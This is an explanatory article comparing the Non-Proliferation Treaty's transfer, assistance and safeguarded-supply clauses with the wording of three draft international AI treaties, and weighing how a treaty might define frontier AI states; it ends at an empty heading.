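# Non-transfer, non-assistance and safeguarded-supply clauses from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in AI treaty drafts

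## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids, and what an AI model consists of

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it now has 191 parties. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967; all others are non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to spread the weapons, and the others promise not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civil nuclear programmes are not used to make weapons.

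Several published drafts of an international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from the first three articles of the NPT. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of them, a full model text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. This text, the MIRI draft, would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

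The core of an AI model is a computer file, so a developer who gives away a copy still has the original, whereas a state that gives away a warhead has one fewer. It is an open question whether "transfer" and "assistance", if borrowed from the nuclear treaty, would have a meaning that governments and inspectors could apply to AI models.

### Articles I and II: transfer and assistance

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the official text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article I places two duties on the nuclear-weapon states.

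The first duty is not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers allies, enemies, companies and armed groups. The duty extends to control over the weapons, so on a plain reading a state could breach it by giving someone else the power to decide on a warhead's use, even if the warhead stayed in the state's own depot. Parties still disagree about what counts as control, chiefly over American weapons stationed in allied countries. The words "directly, or indirectly" also bar transfers through an intermediary.

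The second duty requires a nuclear-weapon state "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them. Article I does not list the forbidden kinds of help, so money, blueprints, training and advice could all qualify if they serve that purpose. A state can also encourage or induce another without sending it anything.

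Article II places matching duties on the non-nuclear-weapon states. They may not receive nuclear weapons, or control over them, "from any transferor whatsoever", and they may not manufacture or otherwise acquire them. They also may not seek or receive any assistance in making such weapons, so a request for help is a breach even if nobody answers it.

The line between transfer and assistance is not perfectly sharp even for warheads. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer* interprets the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It says that a transfer requires the recipient to gain possession or ownership of all the key components, so supplying a missile without its warhead might count only as assistance. But it also treats providing sufficiently detailed technical information about a warhead as an indirect transfer, if the giver knows that the recipient will use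 it to build one. This is one organisation's interpretation of a different treaty, so it does not settle what the NPT means. It is relevant to AI because it implies that providing information alone can count as a transfer.

### Article III: safeguards and supply

Under Article III.1, each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards, which are declarations, measurements and inspections that show whether it has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. They apply to all "source or special fissionable material" in the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA Statute defines source material as natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material as plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. The agency's Board of Governors can add to either list.

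According to the IAEA, safeguards start with a state's report of its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the report with each facility's operating records, verify the inventory itself, and take environmental samples. Tamper-proof seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Routine inspections reach only the points in a facility through which the agency expects material to flow. A supplementary agreement called an Additional Protocol extends access to every building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and requires the state to report research related to its fuel cycle. Its main purpose is to find activities that the state has not declared.

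Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. The assurance these checks provide varies by state. In 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's findings. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities for 75 of these states, but could conclude this only about declared material for the other 63.

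This kind of accounting depends on the physics of the material. Uranium has mass and emits radiation, and a kilogram that leaves one store has to end up somewhere else, so a missing kilogram is evidence that material has been moved. Files can't be accounted for this way, because a developer can copy one without changing the original.

The safeguards duty in Article III.1 does not bind the nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* lists a separate type of agreement for them, called a voluntary offer agreement. El Balad reports that inspectors work at selected facilities in all five states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

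Under Article III.2, each party promises not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply. Supplier states later listed the equipment this phrase covers in "trigger lists". The safeguards must cover the material, so a state that sells an enrichment machine satisfies the treaty if the uranium that runs through the machine is under inspection. Applying the clause to computer chips requires deciding what corresponds to the uranium, and the most likely candidate is the computation that the chips perform.

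Article IV of the treaty also affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses. The ban on assistance therefore applies to help towards a weapon, not to other help such as teaching nuclear physics.

### Two asymmetries in the text

Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons to any recipient, but it bans assistance in making them only when the help goes to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States therefore may not give Britain a warhead, but Article I does not stop it from helping Britain make one, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state.

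The United States and Britain cooperate in this way under a 1958 mutual defence agreement, exchanging nuclear materials, technology and information related to nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*). The British defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told Parliament in 2001 that the agreement and Britain's NPT obligations were "fully compatible" (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 April 2001 vol 367 c97W*). A legal opinion on the website of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, however, calls it "strongly arguable" that renewing the agreement breaches the NPT. The assistance half of Article I gives that opinion little support, because that half does not mention help to a nuclear-weapon state. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, two frontier AI states (those the treaty recognised as already having the most capable systems)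 would be free to help each other build stronger ones.

Article I binds only the nuclear-weapon states, whereas Article III.2 binds "Each State Party", so it covers every supplier, with or without nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues blur this difference in their commentary to the MIRI draft by presenting Article III.2 as a further promise by the nuclear-weapon states. They also quote the controlled items without the condition that makes supply lawful.

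The difference matters for AI because the makers of essential equipment may be outside the countries that train the leading models. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A rule modeled on Article I and addressed only to frontier AI states might not apply to ASML, whereas a rule modeled on Article III.2 would if the Netherlands joined the treaty.

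However, Article III.2 covers only goods. If one non-nuclear-weapon state teaches another to design a warhead, the text of Articles I and III.2 does not forbid the teaching, though the state that learns breaches Article II if it has joined the treaty. This gap is tolerable for nuclear weapons because a design is of little use without fissile material. A drafter might not want to copy the gap into an AI treaty, because know-how makes up more of the product in AI.

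### What a frontier model is made of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its four ingredients are weights, code and data, know-how, and chips.

The weights are the numbers that determine what the model does. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, and engineers set them through training rather than by hand. In training, a program runs data through the model, measures how far the output falls from a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Pre-training, on a very large general dataset, comes first. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions or write software, and anyone who holds the weights can do more post-training later.

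Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The MIRI draft would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues translate these limits into hardware using NVIDIA's H100 chip, which can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. They assume that chips achieve half this speed in practice. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On the same assumptions, nearly 1,200 H100s would complete a run of that size in a month.

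The training code and data are files too, but the know-how is harder to define. Scher and colleagues define the "methods used to create frontier models" to include the model's architecture, ways of selecting and generating data, ways of dividing the work among many chips, and the training algorithms. Some of this is in published papers, some is in private code, and some is known only to the engineers. Better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number today.

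Chips are the only physical ingredient, and few companies can make the best ones. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips that go into them.

Copying a trained model costs far less than training it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, about the capacity of a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer that much in under five hours. The recipient needs chips to run the model, perhaps a few dozen for one of that size, but far fewer than were needed to train it.

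### Three ways to get the benefits

The most complete way to obtain a model is to get a copy of its weights. A thief may steal them, or the developer may share them privately or publish them for anyone to download, run and modify (an open-weight release). Publication is practically irreversible. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and expected the weights of many of them to be public by the time an agreement took effect. They concluded that no agreement could stop people from using those models, but that it could prevent large modifications, which require many chips.

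With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The customer sends a question or task over a network, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer. The provider can keep records, refuse requests or close the account, and a customer whose account is closed is left without a working model. While the service runs, hosted access can give a customer most of a model's economic value and much of its capacity for harm.

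The third way is to learn how to build one's own model. Papers, code, advice and experienced staff all help, but the builder also needs chips, which can be bought or rented. Renting chips differs from hosted access to a model because the customer chooses what to run on them, and can use them to train a model. Under the MIRI draft, member states would by default refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, but Scher and colleagues point out that this alone would not stop those states from renting chips inside member countries. Monitoring of those chips is supposed to catch forbidden training.

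### Pairing the duties with AI objects

Applying the NPT's duties to these ingredients requires first deciding which one corresponds to the bomb. Articles I and II forbid nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons and other states to acquire them, while Article III lets fissile material circulate under inspection. Model weights resemble both weapons and fissile material. Someone could use a sufficiently dangerous model to cause harm as soon as they received it, as with a weapon. But the same weights also have ordinary commercial uses, and further training can make them more dangerous, so in these respects they are more like uranium. Drafters who see weights as weapons will want to forbid their transfer, while those who see them as fissile material will allow it on conditions and will then need inspectors who can keep track of the files.

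The NPT places its duties on states, but private companies train and hold most frontier models. An AI treaty therefore works only if each state takes responsibility for the companies under its jurisdiction, as the MIRI draft requires for training runs.

| NPT duty | Candidate AI object | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not transfer weapons (Art. I) or receive them (Art. II) | A copy of a frontier model's weights | Doubtful: the giver keeps the original, and an open-weight release has no particular recipient |
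| Do not transfer control over weapons (Art. I) or receive it (Art. II) | Hosted access to a model | Doubtful: the customer chooses the task, but the provider can end the service |
| Do not assist, encourage or induce (Art. I); do not seek or receive assistance (Art. II) | Training code, data, methods, expert staff, rented chips | Doubtful: the same help serves permitted AI work, and much of the knowledge is already public |
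| Do not manufacture or otherwise acquire weapons (Art. II) | A training run above a FLOP limit | Fairly well for manufacture, though better methods make any fixed limit looser over time |
| Accept safeguards (Art. III.1) | Inspection of chips and training runs | Well for chips, which inspectors can count; badly for copies of weights |
| Supply listed items only under safeguards (Art. III.2) | AI chips and the machines that make them | Best of the six, though inspectors must follow what the chips compute as well as where they are |

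## Which AI treaty drafts borrow these clauses, and what they changed

Three complete draft treaties on advanced AI, one from 2023 and two from 2025, draw on the NPT. They follow its wording most closely in places such as the preamble and the withdrawal clause. None of them reproduces Article I, the promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, and their rules on transfer and assistance are mostly new.

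### The texts and their authors

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence as a template for governments. He names three sources: the NPT, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also cites TAISC.

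In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft"), which has fifteen articles. In its introduction, the writers warn that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

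The MIRI draft followed in November 2025 and covers the same fifteen subjects as the book draft, in the same order. It clearly descends from that draft, because its commentary still mentions an International Superintelligence Agency, which only the book draft would create. The MIRI draft replaces that agency with a coalition led by the United States and China, and it narrows the ban on research. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026 with the same abstract, including the statement that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

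### Miotti's ban on transfer

Article II.1 of Miotti's treaty obliges each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP. Neither of the other two texts forbids transferring an AI system. Miotti's first article defines nine terms, but not "transfer" or the other prohibited activities. A government could not tell from the treaty whether a company transfers a model when it publishes the weights, sells access over a network, or copies the model to its own data centre abroad.

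The definition of artificial intelligence is also a problem, because it covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning" as well as software and hardware systems. If a technique can be an AI system, teaching it to someone could be a transfer, and the NPT's distinction between transfer and assistance would be lost. This reading is strained, because a technique has no FLOP count until somebody trains a model with it, but a careful drafter would still rule it out.

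The verbs around "transfer" probably matter more than "transfer" itself. The NPT lets nuclear-weapon states keep their warheads, so it needs a separate ban on passing them on. Miotti's treaty forbids every party to allow possession of a prohibited model, so someone in a member state who receives a copy already breaks the rule on possession, whether or not anyone "transferred" it. The separate ban on transfer therefore matters mainly when a copy goes to a non-party, where the rule on possession does not apply.

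Article II does not exempt models that already exist. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It was already at least ten times over Miotti's threshold when he published the treaty, so member states would have had to forbid its possession and use.

The ban on transfer also does not cover systems built with less than 10^24 FLOP. Article II.4 forbids the "development and use" of human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation went into them, but does not forbid their transfer. If a developer built a human-level system with less than 10^24 FLOP and sent it to a laboratory in a state outside the treaty, the development would breach the treaty but the transfer would not. Similarly, Article II.2 requires states to regulate the development and use of systems between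 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, but not their transfer.

The threshold is less certain than it looks because Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would exclude operations at lower precision. Developers do much of their training at lower precision, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they calculate how long a run would take. The book draft and the MIRI draft avoid the problem by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total in whatever format the developer used.

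Miotti's treaty has no clause on assistance or supply. Article V requires states to report large concentrations of advanced hardware, and the preamble expresses support for safeguarding the hardware trade, but no article makes sales conditional on inspection. Article IV, on emergency plans, comes closest to explaining how a model might spread. It requires states to be able to stop the "proliferation" of a dangerous model, for example by withdrawing access provided through a programming interface. So Miotti regards hosted access as one way for a model to proliferate, though he does not link this to the word "transfer".

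The draft's borrowing from the NPT is easier to see elsewhere. Its preamble repeats the NPT's words on the need "to make every effort to avert the danger", but the danger is an AI catastrophe instead of nuclear war. Its Article IX, on ending an AI arms race, closely follows NPT Article VI, on ending the nuclear arms race. Article II.1, by contrast, looks more like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids every party to develop, keep, use or transfer chemical weapons.

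### Article I of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues quote NPT Article I in full as the precedent for their own first article, and MIRI describes that article as modelled on it. The resemblance lies in its function, since both articles open the treaty with its main commitment. The content is different. Under Article I of the MIRI draft, each party:

- does not develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or seek to;
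- prevents anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so;
- does not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards it, as other articles describe them;
- "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent such development in non-parties.

The draft by Scher and colleagues omits the words "transfer" and "control", as well as the promise not to help others acquire what the treaty bans. They argue that refraining from assisting, encouraging or inducing others would not be enough. Under the NPT, a state that has helped nobody has kept its promise, even if a neighbour builds a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they want parties to act against its development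 by non-parties.

The NPT forbids parties from giving assistance, whereas Article I of the MIRI draft may require a party to assist other parties that are trying to stop a project.

It is less clear how much the new duty demands. Because the clause uses the word "or", parties can choose between helping and not obstructing, so a party could comply by doing nothing. MIRI accepts this reading, explaining that the article does not oblige signatories to enforce the prohibition on non-signatories. Article X is consistent with it, since it encourages but does not require parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-parties. Yet doing nothing could still be a large concession, because Article I does not define "reasonable measures" and a later article authorises steps that range from sanctions to, as a last resort, military strikes. A country that traded heavily with a non-party would be promising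 not to obstruct an attack on that non-party, if the attack counted as reasonable.

The book draft uses almost the same words for this duty, requiring that each party "shall assist, or not impede" such measures. Many obligations in the MIRI draft are in the present tense. For example, a party "does not develop" superintelligence, where the book draft uses "shall not". Other obligations in the MIRI draft, such as the duty to report monitored training runs, use "shall".

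Scher and colleagues also cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which may be a better precedent than the NPT for stopping a technology before it exists. The protocol prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids parties to transfer them "to any State or non-State entity". Scher and colleagues object that this language would not stop anyone from testing such a system or making one by accident, so their Article I also covers activities that advance towards superintelligence. They keep the protocol's preventive purpose but leave out its ban on transfer.

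### What the MIRI draft does with model files

No article of the MIRI draft contains a general ban on transferring weights. "Transfer" in Article V means moving chips between sites, and in Article VI it means passing chips or chip-making equipment to another owner. Article VIII forbids parties to assist, encourage or share banned research. A few provisions do concern model files, or could:

| Provision | What it requires | Effect on weights |
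|---|---|---|
| Art. IV.2(c) | Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility | Stops inspectors from leaving with a copy |
| Art. IV.2(d) | On request, a party gives the coalition's technical body saved copies of a model from a monitored training run, including the final version | Requires a transfer of weights |
| Art. XIII.2 | Parties gain no access to models they did not train, unless the owner grants it | Leaves the decision to the owner |
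| Art. XV.3 | A withdrawing state gives up or disables its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" | Does not name weights |

Article XIII.2 comes closest to a non-transfer rule, but it allows a transfer if the owner consents. The NPT forbids the owner to consent, so the United States, for example, may not agree to give a warhead away.

Articles X.4 and XIII.2 of the draft may also conflict. Article X.4 requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a saved copy of a model counts as information relevant to compliance, both governments would get it, even though Article XIII.2 denies them access to models they did not train. The book draft avoids this conflict because its agency shares information about a declared training run only when it finds a violation.

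The omission of a general ban seems deliberate. MIRI states that software is considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons, and that the draft therefore works mainly through hardware. Scher and colleagues also want to stop dangerous models from being trained, which would leave no dangerous weights to pass on. They would let existing models stay in use and forbid only further training above 10^23 FLOP.

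This approach depends on existing models being fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They add that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. The draft's lack of a rule on weights would then become a serious weakness, because its inspections would not reach a copy in a country outside the treaty. The draft's restrictions on chips would make a large model harder to run there, but a few dozen chips might be enough.

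The appendices do mention weights. In a hypothetical staged path to the agreement, the United States and China would first exchange yearly reports on their most consequential systems. These reports would exclude weights and algorithms. A list of suggested preparatory steps includes working with China on standards for open-weight models and their evaluation, and gives biological weapons as an example of the risk. These are diplomatic proposals and create no obligations in the treaty text.

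Suppose a company in a member state trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty took effect, and then sends the weights to a laboratory in a country that has not joined. Miotti's treaty requires the company's government to prohibit this, if sending a file counts as a transfer. Under the book draft and the MIRI draft, the government has no specific duty to stop it. Sending the weights alone would not clearly break any rule in those two drafts, but including a banned training method would be sharing banned research.

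### The clauses side by side

The table sets the three drafts against the NPT. "Parties" means all member states, without distinction.

| Text | Who is bound | Transfer clause | Assistance clause | Supply clause | Distance from NPT wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Nuclear-weapon states (Art. I); other parties (Art. II); every supplier (Art. III.2) | No transfer of weapons, or of control over them | No help to non-nuclear-weapon states in getting weapons | Listed items to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | None |
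| Miotti, 2023 | Parties | Parties prohibit transfer of systems above 10^24 FLOP (Art. II.1) | None | None; parties report large hardware concentrations (Art. V) | Far on transfer; close in the preamble and on the arms race |
| If Anyone Builds It (book draft), 2025 | Parties | Chips and chip-making equipment; no general ban for weights | No help with banned research (Art. VIII); help, or do not impede, measures against development in non-parties (Art. I) | Tracked sales between parties; presumption of denial to non-parties (Art. VI) | Partial on assistance; close on withdrawal |
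| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft), 2025 | Parties | As in the book draft | As in the book draft (Arts. I and VIII.4) | As in the book draft, but equipment sales between parties need approval from the US and China (Art. VI.4) | As in the book draft |

All three AI drafts drop the NPT's division of parties into two classes with different substantive duties. The 2025 texts instead distinguish parties from non-parties. Non-parties may not own or operate the more powerful AI chips, and parties must presume against selling chips to them. These rules are stricter than NPT Article III.2, which allows a supplier to sell nuclear material to a state outside the treaty if safeguards apply.

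Article VIII of the two 2025 drafts follows the wording of NPT Article I most closely. It keeps "assist" and "encourage", replaces "induce" with "share", and lists examples such as funding, teaching and publishing. The NPT forbids helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire a weapon, whereas the AI drafts forbid helping anyone with banned research. Two frontier AI states therefore could not help each other with that research, which wording like the NPT's would allow.

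No draft keeps the NPT's rule on control. Scher and colleagues come close in their commentary, where they note that parties could go further and bar non-parties from renting chips or using models over a network, but their articles include neither restriction.

The 2025 drafts copy the NPT most closely in their withdrawal clause. As in NPT Article X, a party may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised "the supreme interests of its country". The drafts extend the notice period from the NPT's three months to twelve, during which the withdrawing state must give up its large chip clusters.

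### The case for borrowing

Almost every state has joined the NPT, so most governments already have officials and lawyers who have worked with its terms, and a negotiator does not have to persuade them that states can accept such promises. Scher and colleagues value precedent for this reason, but they add that it shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work for AI.

Tested wording also has fewer accidental ambiguities. The NPT's "undertakes not to transfer" is plainly a promise, whereas the MIRI draft's "does not develop" could be read as a description of what parties already do. A court would probably still treat it as binding, given the rest of the text, but the change has no benefit and gives a reluctant government room to dispute the obligation.

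The disagreement over American weapons in allied countries shows that borrowing the term "control" for AI would cause problems where a state keeps the object in one place but shares the decision to use it. Hosted access to a model raises a similar question, and none of the three AI drafts has a term for it.

Another advantage of general verbs is that a ban on helping "in any way" doesn't need updating as training becomes more efficient, whereas a numerical threshold does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for five years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, since 3^5 is 243. A ban on transferring systems "above 10^24 FLOP" would then miss many models its drafters would have wanted to cover. Miotti expects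 this and requires a review of his thresholds at least once a year.

Scher and colleagues give the main argument against relying on general wording, which is that numerical limits prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Two governments can disagree about whether a test is large, but they have much less to disagree about once they have measured its yield. There is no comparable way to measure "assist." An AI treaty could set a numerical limit for training runs and use a general verb for help, which is roughly what the 2025 drafts do.

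### The case against borrowing

Article III of the NPT can require "safeguards" in a few lines because the IAEA, founded more than a decade earlier, could work out the details with each state. If Anyone Builds It says in a note that no equivalent body exists for AI, so its draft treaty has to create one. Miotti's treaty only commits states to negotiate about an agency, so a clause allowing chip sales "only under safeguards" would have no settled meaning there until those negotiations succeeded.

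Another objection is that copying the NPT means copying a system with a known failure rate. The NPT is often credited with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it would otherwise have been, and most people would call that a success despite the four exceptions. The MIRI draft, however, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a co-author of the draft published by FAR.AI, argues that the treaty has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

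The objection depends on the premise that one failure would be fatal. Anyone who accepts that premise will see non-transfer as secondary and put most of the effort into preventing development, as the MIRI draft does. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually, through misuse by more and more actors, could reasonably settle for a non-transfer clause that slows the spread, even if it sometimes fails.

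The NPT also addresses deliberate acts with a weapon whose effects are known. States had built and tested nuclear bombs long before 1968, and nobody makes one by accident. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and Scher and colleagues fear that a developer could create it unintentionally. A duty not to transfer does little to prevent that. It is better suited to dangerous models that already exist, which the 2025 drafts mostly do not regulate.

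Finally, the MIRI draft uses familiar terms in ways that can mislead. A diplomat who knows the NPT would expect clauses on "transfer" to cover the dangerous object itself. In the MIRI draft they cover hardware, so a state could comply with all of them while its companies gave away the weights of every model trained before the agreement. The draft also uses "assist" in one article for help that states promise to give and in another for help they are forbidden to give. Neither choice is a mistake, but both make it easier for states to sign the same text with different ideas of what they have promised.

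These are reasons to adapt the nuclear clauses rather than drop them. A treaty like Miotti's could keep the verb "transfer" if its definitions listed the acts the word covers: sending a file to a named recipient, publishing it for anyone to download, or leaving it on a server and letting others use it. Drafters would need to decide on each act separately, because each gives the recipient something different.

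## Which states count as frontier AI states

An AI treaty that copied Article I of the NPT would have to define the frontier AI states that the article would bind. Miotti's treaty, the book draft and the MIRI draft don't need this definition because they give every party the same substantive duties.

### How the NPT drew its line

Under Article IX.3 of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. According to a history by Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed this rule in their joint draft of 24 August 1967. The history is on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Without a cutoff date, a state that built a bomb later could have claimed the same status. The date was already almost eight months past when the two countries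 proposed it, so no state could rush to meet it.

The rule leaves almost no room for dispute, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and usually leaves radioactive traces, which other governments can detect. The word "exploded" also means that parties don't have to investigate secret stockpiles, such as the one Israel has never acknowledged. A state's attitude to the treaty doesn't affect its classification either. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, China called the treaty discriminatory and France declined to sign it, yet both counted as nuclear-weapon states from the start. They joined in 1992.

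The 1967 cutoff provides this certainty, but it also closes the class to new members. India tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, but they and Israel could join the treaty only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* notes that recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would require amending that date. Under Article VIII.2, in the text published by UNODA, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors and all five nuclear-weapon states, each of which can therefore block the addition of a sixth.

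India had other reasons besides the date for refusing to sign. *NPT@50*, a study by the Indian defence institute IDSA, uses government papers from April 1968 to show that officials had decided against signing before the final joint draft appeared. They wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. They also planned to support proposals for stronger disarmament terms and then say that these did not go far enough.

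India had not yet tested a nuclear device in 1968, so a rule that admitted it as a nuclear power would have needed a cutoff date at least six years in the future. Such a date would have given other capable states a reason to test as well.

### Why AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

A company can finish a training run inside a data centre without telling anyone. Releasing the model is public, but the company can postpone the release or use the model privately. Even for released models, outsiders often do not know how much computation went into them. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some of the notable models they plotted, because developers publish too little. There is also no clear threshold, like the explosion of a bomb, at which a model becomes "frontier", since a run of 10^24 FLOP differs only slightly from one of 9 × 10^23.

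A second difficulty is that companies hold the models and most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A treaty would need a rule for assigning companies to states. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. Dror Poleg, who publishes a dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, divides the computation behind multinational models equally among the countries involved. That is reasonable for a chart, but a treaty has to settle whether Britain counts as a frontier AI state.

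Chips are also hard to assign to a single state, even though they have a physical location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. The owner is not always the user either, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the capacity developers use separately from the capacity they own. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi, rented to a French developer, could count towards the United States, the United Arab Emirates or France.

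### Four possible definitions

The simplest definition is a list: "Frontier AI states are the People's Republic of China and the United States of America." It requires no measurement, and every government knows what it is signing. But the list would become outdated if the leading states changed. If the treaty otherwise followed the NPT, a South Korean company that built the world's best model in 2030 would put its country in breach, while an American company could build the same model lawfully. A listed state would also keep its privileges if it fell behind, which could happen to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips.

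A cut-off date would follow Article IX.3 more closely. The clause could read, "A frontier AI state is one where a developer with its headquarters there trained and released a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP before 1 January 2026." OpenAI passed that threshold with GPT-4 in 2023. The definition fails if a developer that never published its compute figures later claims, with its government's support, to have passed the threshold before the cut-off, because other parties would have to trust the company's records or reject them.

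A threshold could apply to the computation used in training or to installed chips. The chip version might read, "A frontier AI state is one with at least one million H100-equivalents installed and operating on its territory", where an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Inspectors can count chips, but a fixed number soon admits more states than its drafters intended. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. A country with 300,000 that kept pace with this growth would qualify in about a year. A threshold set as a share of world capacity would avoid this problem, but a state could then lose its status because other states bought more chips. A fixed training threshold would also admit more states over time, and it would depend on the developers'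 own figures.

The fourth option is a capability test: "A frontier AI state is one where a developer has trained a model that passes the tests in Annex A under international supervision." This comes closest to measuring what makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit training by capability, but they limit it by computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. That problem is smaller when classifying states, because testers can examine a finished model.

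However, a developer could hide its best model if its government did not want the duties of a frontier AI state. A developer whose government wanted the status could adapt an open-weight model that is only slightly behind the leading ones and present it as its own. The test also rewards states for building a dangerous system, which the treaty is supposed to discourage.

### Applying the definitions to five states

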